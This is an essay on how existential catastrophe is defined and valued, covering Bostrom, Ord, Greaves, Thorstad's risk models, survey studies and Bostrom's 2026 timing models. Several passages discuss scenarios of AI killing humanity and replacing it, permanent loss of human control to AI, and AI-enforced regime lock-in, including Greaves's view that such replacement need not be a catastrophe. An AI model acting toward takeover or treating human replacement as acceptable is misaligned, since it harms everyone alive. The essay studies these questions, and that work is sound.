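Technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to their maximum, sounds less transhumanist than "posthumanity". The word "desirable" also allows for other values. Leon Kass, who thought that much of what makes life good depends on mortality, could accept the definition and argue that abolishing death would destroy our potential. But he would find the four classes of catastrophe harder to accept, because they include a world that levels off before technological maturity, however well its people live.

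Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *The Precipice* sorts such catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described survivors of a ruined environment who can never be more than foragers, and a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. People can dread both outcomes without having transhumanist hopes. But Ord also said that physics, biology and psychology set almost no known limits on how good the future could be. Someone who believes this will think that even a comfortable version of the present, continued indefinitely, would be a small fraction of what humanity could have had.

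The forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* mentions losses of potential such as a world that locks in one fundamentalist religion, or one whose people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. It adds that some such transitions could happen with little or no bloodshed.

### Expected value and existential hope

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tested these definitions on invented cases. In one, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Bostrom's definition places the catastrophe at the regime's takeover, when most of the damage was done, while a definition that counts only extinction places it at the eruption.

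His definition has trouble with a takeover that people have a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event we should try to prevent. If it is one, and people later escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". Expected value is the average worth of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a takeover that leaves a small chance of escape is an existential catastrophe, and if that chance later disappears, a second one has occurred.

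Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite of an existential catastrophe. They call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using a word Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one, and an escape from the totalitarian regime would be another. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord also noticed that Bostrom's definition compares the actual future with the best one we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They found this unnatural. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they thought it clearer to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. The choice of words affects how people think about AI. Someone who sees friendly superintelligence as a possible eucatastrophe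 can regard its absence as a missed opportunity, whereas under Bostrom's definition its permanent absence may be a disaster.

### A peaceful world that counts as a catastrophe

Suppose humanity settles for good at roughly the technology of the year 2000, abolishes war and poverty, and lives this way for a million years, with most people reaching 85 in good health. Bostrom's 2013 scheme classes this as permanent stagnation, a form of existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In his 2002 scheme it would have been a "crunch". The 2002 paper lists a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade among the endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but most people would still be surprised that only the first scenario counts as an existential catastrophe.

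His classification has some merit. A civilisation that stopped developing would eventually be destroyed by an asteroid it could not deflect or die out on a planet it could not leave. Most of the lives that could have been lived would then be lost, which matters even to someone who cares only about ordinary human lives. The word "permanent" also excludes a great deal. A century-long ban on advanced AI would be a delay, and nobody who introduced a ban could be sure that it would last for ever.

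But the first of these replies is about survival over hundreds of millions of years. It does not explain why a future in which everyone lives well for the next million years should be classed with one in which everyone dies. That requires believing that the missing future would be enormously better or larger than the one people get, as transhumanists did from the start.

### Human deaths that may not count

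Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "the human species" because he saw no reason to think that a biological category matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, he wrote, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord likewise says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them.

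Both men seem to have had in mind a gradual change in which nobody is killed, but their definitions do not require this. If an AI killed every human and then built a rich and happy civilisation of its own, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived, and its potential might be largely fulfilled.

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, openly accepts this implication in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). In her view, humans are special from an impartial point of view because of their high degree of sentience and intelligence. If other beings with those properties replaced us, including artificial ones, that need not be an existential catastrophe. She adds in a footnote that even a takeover by AI without feelings need not be such a catastrophe, if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well.

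The definition measures how much of the long future is lost, so it would be unfair to infer from it that these writers don't mind the killing. The deaths of eight billion people would be an atrocity on any ordinary moral view, whether or not the word "existential" applied. Some people go further and say that replacement by worthy successors would be acceptable or even good, but accepting the definition does not commit anyone to that claim.

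The definition can also be too broad, as Convergence Analysis points out. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, or if aliens eventually made good use of our part of the universe, the loss of humanity's potential would still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even though it might not be overwhelmingly bad.

### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. Suppose a forecaster believes that exactly one of five things will happen, with the chances below.

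| Invented outcome | Chance | Human extinction | Lost potential, if the successors fulfil it | Lost potential, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone dies and AI successors flourish | 3% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans live for ever under AI rule | 8% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI is banned for ever | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| None of these | 75% | No | No | No |
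| **Total** | **100%** | **7%** | **22%** | **25%** |

The forecaster can truthfully put the risk of human extinction at 7% and the risk of existential catastrophe at 22% or 25%. The successors account for only three points of the difference, and most of it comes from worlds in which humans survive.

People who accept every probability in the table could still reach different totals. Someone who thinks humans might live splendidly under benevolent AI rule would subtract the 8%, and someone content with a world permanently without advanced AI would subtract the 10%. Someone who accepts both outcomes, and the successors as well, would be left with 4%. The risk of lost potential can therefore range from 4% to 25%, depending on which outcomes a person counts as losses.

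The totals can also move in different directions. Suppose a treaty prevented both kinds of extinction but raised the chance of a permanent ban by those same 7 percentage points. The chance of human extinction would fall to zero, but the chance of lost potential would rise from 22% to 25% for someone who accepted the successors and stay at 25% for someone who did not.

### Amodei's memo of 2022

People who run AI companies also use the broad definition, or something close to it. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported on an internal memo from court records that Dario Amodei wrote in 2022, the year after he co-founded Anthropic. According to the excerpt on Slashdot, Amodei estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He added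 that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons".

The sentence closely follows the two halves of Bostrom's definition. "Destruction" presumably covers extinction. "Stunting" implies growth that should have happened and did not, which could include a permanent dictatorship, a humanity kept by machines, or a civilisation that survives in a much reduced state. The sentence gives a single range of 20 to 30 percent for all of these outcomes together, so readers can't tell whether Amodei thought extinction made up nearly all of that risk or a small part of it.

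Amodei's wording is also narrower than Bostrom's in one respect: it covers only what AGI leads to, so on the most natural reading a permanent ban would not count. The invented forecaster above would therefore answer Amodei's question with 15%, after answering slightly different questions with 7%, 22% and 25%.

This matters because the public also hears warnings about extinction alone. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that, before Anthropic's stock-market launch in November 2026, one of its safety researchers said the company believed AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. A reader who saw both statements might easily conclude that Amodei had put the chance of everyone's death at one in four. The memo does not support that conclusion, and one informal sentence from four years earlier is weak evidence of what he believes now.

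### Greaves on what "potential" means

Greaves thinks the broad concept is worth having but needs a more careful definition. She begins with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds that it doesn't even capture the kind of extinction people worry about. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry is that it will die out early. Our descendants might also belong to a different species or live on other planets without anything having gone wrong. Her best version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

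That still leaves out outcomes she considers similarly bad. A nuclear war could leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime could make most future lives miserable. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction more likely.

Definitions based on "potential" are supposed to cover such cases, but Greaves shows that the word is ambiguous. If it means the value of the best future still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed no potential, since the best future remains possible. If it means the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on, the definition still fails, because it leaves out the very reason a permanent dictatorship is bad, that we do not expect people to act well under it. Greaves concludes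 that "potential" is useful only if it means expected value, and that it would be less confusing to use that term instead.

Her own definition is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, with the added condition that the loss be permanent. She adds it because of an imaginary sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people during this century, after which life returns to normal. That could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would, but it is unlike the dangers people actually face. Leaving permanence aside, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

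*E*(now) − *E*(if *C*) > *α* × [*E*(now) − *E*(if *X*)]

Here *E* is expected value, and *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the full value of humanity's future, and *α* is the fraction of it that has to be lost. Greaves says that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold.

The interpretation of "if *C*" affects which events count as existential catastrophes. Suppose a dictatorship has taken over the world and, unknown to its subjects, AI has made it impossible to remove. When they find out, their estimate of the future's value collapses. If "if *C*" means "given the news that *C* has happened", the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, even though the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery changed nothing. Greaves therefore prefers to consider what *C* would bring about, which philosophers call counterfactual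 imaging. On this reading the discovery does not count, because learning that the dictatorship cannot be removed does not make it so.

The formula gives a more interesting answer than Bostrom's classes do about a permanent ban on advanced AI, because the answer depends on how likely a good future is without the ban. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good future with AI is worth 100, a permanent ban is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0, and that without a ban we get either the good future or extinction. An optimist who gives the good future a 60% chance expects a value of 60. A ban would cut this to 10, a loss of 83%, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half. A pessimist who gives the good future a 5% chance expects a value of 5, which the ban would double. This would make the ban a eucatastrophe for the pessimist, since Greaves describes a eucatastrophe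 as a gain comparable to or greater than everything the future was already worth.

The optimist and the pessimist agree about how good each outcome would be and disagree only about how dangerous AI is. A person can therefore share the most ambitious transhumanist hopes, think that AI will probably kill everyone, and consistently welcome a permanent ban. Under the expected-value definition, stagnation is a catastrophe only if the hoped-for future has a fairly good chance of being achieved.

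### Reporting extinction separately

Even people who prefer the broad concept often recommend the narrower term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise writers to say "extinction risk" where it is adequate, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* includes the distinction between existential catastrophe and extinction among those that are arguably obvious but often overlooked. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp propose that researchers separate the study of extinction from its ethics. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, treats "existential risk" as a closely related term rather than a synonym.

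Two forecasters who give different probabilities that every human being will die by 2100 disagree about the facts, and evidence could in principle resolve their disagreement. But if they give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, which also counts lost potential, they may agree about every fact and differ only over whether a world without advanced AI would be a tragedy. More evidence about AI would not settle that question. Anyone who averages the two probabilities, or compares them with the risk of nuclear war, is mixing a prediction with a value judgement.

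Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help much. She argues that people with different values will either agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree on how bad they are, or agree on how bad existential catastrophes are but disagree on which events count, and that neither situation is clearly better for discussion. That seems right for a conversation between philosophers, who can explain what they mean, but it is less convincing for a single percentage in a memo or newspaper, where readers can't tell which values went into it.

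Greaves's defence of the broad concept is stronger. Not everyone thinks early extinction would be enormously bad. Some people hold a person-affecting view, on which only effects on particular people count, and may see no great loss if future people never exist. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Greaves points out that even people with these views are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as one of the worst things that could happen. A forecaster who reported only the risk of extinction would leave out an outcome these people fear more than extinction.

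The two arguments are compatible. Greaves herself suggests that scientists could use the evaluative concept to choose which events to study, and then analyse those events in more neutral terms. She gives the lock-in of a regime by AI as an example. Forecasters could likewise give separate probabilities that all humans die, that humans survive but permanently lose control to AI, and that a government or company uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Readers could then add up the probabilities of whichever outcomes they consider catastrophes.

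## How a vast future raises the stakes

If losing humanity's potential counts as a catastrophe, then the greater the potential, the worse the catastrophe. Bostrom's estimate of that potential is the best known, and it is large enough to outweigh almost anything else a person might care about. His critics mostly accept his arithmetic but dispute his assumptions.

### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives an advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay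 in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

Bostrom gave a lower figure for readers who doubt, as David Pearce does, that a conventional computer can support a unified mind. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, a second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, entirely because the higher one assumes that computers can run minds whose lives are worth as much as ours.

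To conclude from the number of possible lives that their absence is a loss, Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living, that value adds up across people, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. He argues that the last two assumptions could be much weaker without changing the result, and that welfare may include friendship, noble character and beauty as well as pleasure. But the argument requires an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever exist.

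This way of counting did not begin with transhumanists' plans for space. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, estimated that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming a population of ten billion would otherwise last a billion years. It also raised a question about such a loss: "a cost to whom?" Someone with a person-affecting view can answer that it is a cost to nobody.

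### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put preventing extinction ahead of speeding up technology, even though these figures seem to give an overwhelming reason for speed. His reason was that extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it.

Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of that value. If humanity's survival is otherwise nearly certain, one extra percentage point of existential risk also reduces the expected value by about 1%. If survival is less certain, reducing the risk by one point is worth an even longer delay. Raising the chance of survival from 49% to 50% would justify waiting twenty million years, because 50% of 980 million years equals 49% of a billion. This is why Bostrom could say that one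 point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

Nobody can delay AI for that long, but the same calculation applies to shorter pauses. Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, so a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than about a millionth of a percentage point.

Other events during the pause matter much more than the lost time. Ord puts the existential risk from nature, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. Ten more years of exposure to that risk reduces the future's expected value a thousand times as much as the lost decade does. Bostrom's argument therefore shows that safety matters more than speed, but leaves open whether waiting is safer.

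Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", and most later writers kept this part of his argument. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use that phrase for the loss of the whole future, although Bostrom's paper was about the value lost by delaying technological development.

Bostrom also saw that the conclusion changes on a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster he put on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. But if a Singularity or a cure for ageing might let some people now alive enjoy the vast future, they could miss it through old age as well as extinction, so speed becomes important again. He returned to this trade-off between speed and safety in 2026.

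In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the argument works with a much smaller future. A population of one billion on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

He then considered software minds spread through space, which he thought could live at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If that figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point still saves 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (Bostrom's own answer, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is only 10²⁰, but the slip makes no difference to the argument.)

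The Earth-bound version involves no uploading, enhancement or space travel, so rejecting transhumanism is not a sufficient reason to reject it. But it requires humanity to last about a thousand times as long as a typical species.

### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption about survival, while granting the impersonal view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) notes that many people who think it astronomically valuable to reduce existential risk also think the risk is very high. Ord, for instance, puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad shows that a higher risk often makes prevention less valuable, though one might expect the opposite.

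His simplest model comes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

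Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out because when risk is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the future saved by removing it is shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

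The result is worse for pessimists if we measure the reduction in percentage points. A reduction of a given size is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds a twentieth of a century, or five years, to humanity's expected future. On Bostrom's figures, it adds ten million years. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about later centuries. Bostrom assumes that if humanity survives this century it will last about a billion years, whereas in Thorstad's model it faces the same risk again every century.

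The claim about a millionth of a percentage point has the same weakness. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would have almost a million zeros after the decimal point. Raising that chance to a millionth of a percentage point would require holding the risk to about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. A tiny reduction in the total risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his follow-up paper, Thorstad has since argued that leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk because they leave out morally relevant factors.

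Thorstad also tests whether the argument holds if civilisation grows. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, abolishing this century's risk is worth *v*/*r* instead of *v*. At a risk of 20%, that is five present centuries, which Thorstad calls "not yet astronomical" in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. If people settled space in every direction at a fixed speed, the value of each century might instead grow with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 present centuries if the risk per century is 20%, but about 75 million if it is 0.2%. Expansion into space therefore raises the stakes far more for someone who thinks humanity is fairly safe than for someone who expects disaster. When risk is high, even reducing it in every future century adds little value. In the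 simple model, with a risk of 20%, a cut of a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of a century.

A related economics paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), models how people respond to their own mortality and to the risk of human extinction. In the model, knowing that they will die makes people impatient, but having children can at least partly offset this. The risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume early if there may be no future. Acknowledging the risk therefore "reduces the incentive to prevent it", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

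### The time of perils

The usual answer to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* explains the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. He imagined that civilisations on many worlds acquired technology that could destroy them, and that some learned to limit its use while others perished.

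Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical stakes, and works out what it would take. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls for good to a lower level *s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which never exceeds one century's worth. The second is the improved chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a present risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the following number of centuries:

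| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger must therefore be brief and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should put great effort into surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would be wiser to enjoy the time they have.

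To bring the expected future back to Bostrom's billion years, the later risk would have to fall even further than in the bottom row of the table, to about one in ten million per century. That is a thousandth of Ord's estimate for natural risk alone. If humanity eliminated every danger of its own making and faced only natural ones, its expected future would be about a million years, close to the lifespan of a typical species. Reaching a billion would require both surviving AI and near-perfect protection from asteroids, supervolcanoes and every dangerous technology that anyone might ever invent.

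Thorstad considers three ways such safety might come about. One is that humanity will grow wiser, as Ord and Sagan hope. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the foreseeable improvements are too small. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. For their governments, uniting all countries would multiply the number of people whose safety they had to consider by at most twenty. He thinks the argument needs a change many times larger.

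Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but notes that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption drives the risk, while pessimists mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could direct one towards it. And the result depends on societies spending the optimal amount on safety, which pessimists deny.

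The third possibility is to settle other planets, which would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a superintelligence able to take control of the Earth. Distance might protect settlements around many stars, but humanity is many millennia from building them, and the argument works only if the danger ends soon.

Many people who worry about AI have a fourth possibility in mind, that a safe superintelligence could manage all the other risks, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent. Yudkowsky had a similar idea in 1999, when he defined success as the existence of a mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. This argument matters most here, but Thorstad mentions it in a footnote without answering it, because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper.

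This AI argument explains better than the others how the dangerous period could be short, since the invention that creates most of the danger would also end it, possibly within decades. But it takes as fact the utopian hope that superintelligence would solve humanity's problems. That assumption makes the future after AI look safe and therefore long, so even a small reduction in AI risk looks enormously valuable. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, or expects many rival systems with no one in overall control, has no such reason to assume a future lasting a billion years.

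Thorstad's general objection also applies to the AI argument. He asks why the dangers should shrink when future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours. A superintelligence would speed up the invention of weapons as well as defences, so it would have to control how people everywhere used them, and do so for millions of years without breaking down or being corrupted. An agent with that much power might be hard to distinguish from the permanent world regime that Ord and Greaves count as a catastrophe. The argument therefore works only if the agent stays benevolent as well as powerful.

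### Small chances of enormous payoffs

Defenders of the astronomical stakes can reply that the time of perils hypothesis only has to be possible. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be far below the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed, since another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

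When estimates of annual risk differ, averaging the expected futures they imply favours the longer one. A risk of 0.1% a year implies an expected future of about 1,000 years, and a risk of 0.01% implies about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect about 5,500. Relying on a single pessimistic figure therefore understates the expected future, though 5,500 years is still far less than a billion.

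Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, but gives a 1% chance to near-permanent safety after this century. A percentage point of risk reduction is worth five years in the first scenario and ten million in the second. The average is about 100,000 years, almost all of it from the unlikely scenario. The value of reducing risk therefore depends mainly on whether that scenario is given a 1% or a 0.001% chance, and nobody has much evidence for choosing between them.

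Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the worry that expected-value reasoning lets a tiny probability of a huge payoff override any ordinary good. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives makes this worry especially serious. Someone who took the figure literally should let a billion people die to reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, a change too small for anyone to detect.

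Bostrom also noted that saving a billion people would itself change existential risk, for better or worse, and he thought this indirect effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. But if we don't know whether the effect is good or bad, we can't use the calculation to decide whether to save them. He offered his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, and accepted that there are other moral ends.

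Most arguments for working on AI risk do not depend on such tiny probabilities. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. Thorstad also allows that some efforts may be worthwhile for their benefits to people now alive. The vast future matters more when the risk can be reduced only minutely, or when choosing between preventing extinction and preventing a disaster that would kill most people but not all.

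### What people say when told the future will be good

Derek Parfit, who helped inspire longtermism, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He expected most people to think the opposite.

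Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people judge human extinction to be "uniquely bad". They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers treated choosing the second and third as judging extinction uniquely bad.

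The study randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, the "utopia" version, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

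The main samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The researchers also used an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the percentage of those giving the expected ranking who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
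|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most members of the public shared Parfit's judgement only after reading about a wonderful future. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. These results are good evidence that hopes for the future affect how people judge extinction, at least when those hopes are vivid.

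It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the quality of the future. The utopia version also drew attention to the future's length, and it stated that all human knowledge and culture would be lost if everyone died, which the plain question did not mention. The long-term reminder raised the figure by less, which helps separate quality from length, but that version did not mention lost culture either. The utopia version also guaranteed a good future, whereas Thorstad objects that survival this century guarantees very little.

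In one study, most people devoted to reducing existential risk judged extinction uniquely bad even when the question did not describe a utopian future. They may already have had a long and happy future in mind, or they may have joined the cause because they thought extinction uniquely bad for other reasons. Only 28 of them answered this version of the question and 37 answered the version describing a utopia, which is too few to determine which explanation is right.

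Schubert and his colleagues replicated the utopia result in the American and Oxford samples, but no independent team seems to have done so. The closest later work, which shares one of their authors, is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). It found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. In one of the American samples, people ranked preventing it sixth among eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

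Coleman and colleagues also tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 568 Americans, some participants took a short course in expected-value reasoning, which taught that unlikely disasters can deserve attention if enough is at stake. The course did not lead them to give extinction a higher priority. In another experiment, with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which they said extinction should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But their preferences hardly changed when they compared extinction directly with other problems.

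Neither experiment described a utopian future, so the results don't contradict those of 2019. They do suggest that people may accept that more is at stake without giving extinction a higher priority. This may be because people care more about relieving the suffering of those now alive than about safeguarding humanity's future, an explanation the researchers mention but did not test rigorously.

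## What delay costs people now alive

On a person-affecting view, speed matters because people now alive could die before a cure for ageing arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this point, which Bostrom had made in "Astronomical Waste", into a series of models. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose tens of millions of lives. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

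The paper measures outcomes by the length and quality of people's lives. It leaves out future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He estimates that without it, the average person would live 40 more years, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average and die mostly from external causes such as accidents.

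Suppose a launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97%, people would have an average of 42 years left, slightly more than the 40 they have now. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

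*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after the launch. At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so 40 years means *m*₀ = 1/40 and 1,400 years means *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97% to 98.6% in the first example and from 33% to 67% in the second.

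These thresholds depend heavily on transhumanist hopes. Someone who expects superintelligence to make lives neither longer nor better should accept no risk, since the right-hand side is then zero. The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is also artificial, because the practical disagreement is about how long to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence built eventually.

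### How long to wait

Waiting helps if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let *P*₀ be the risk of launching today, and suppose it falls continuously at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *P*₀e^(−*kt*). In an appendix, Bostrom gives the expected remaining years of life as

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by life expectancy afterwards. To find the best date, set the derivative to zero and cancel the common factor. Writing *P* for the risk that remains at launch, this gives

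*m*₁ − *m*₀ + *P*(*m*₀ + *k*) = 0, or *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

With *k* = 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about nine and a half years. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because he defines 10% annual progress as removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *k* equal to 0.105 and the risk at launch 18.6%.

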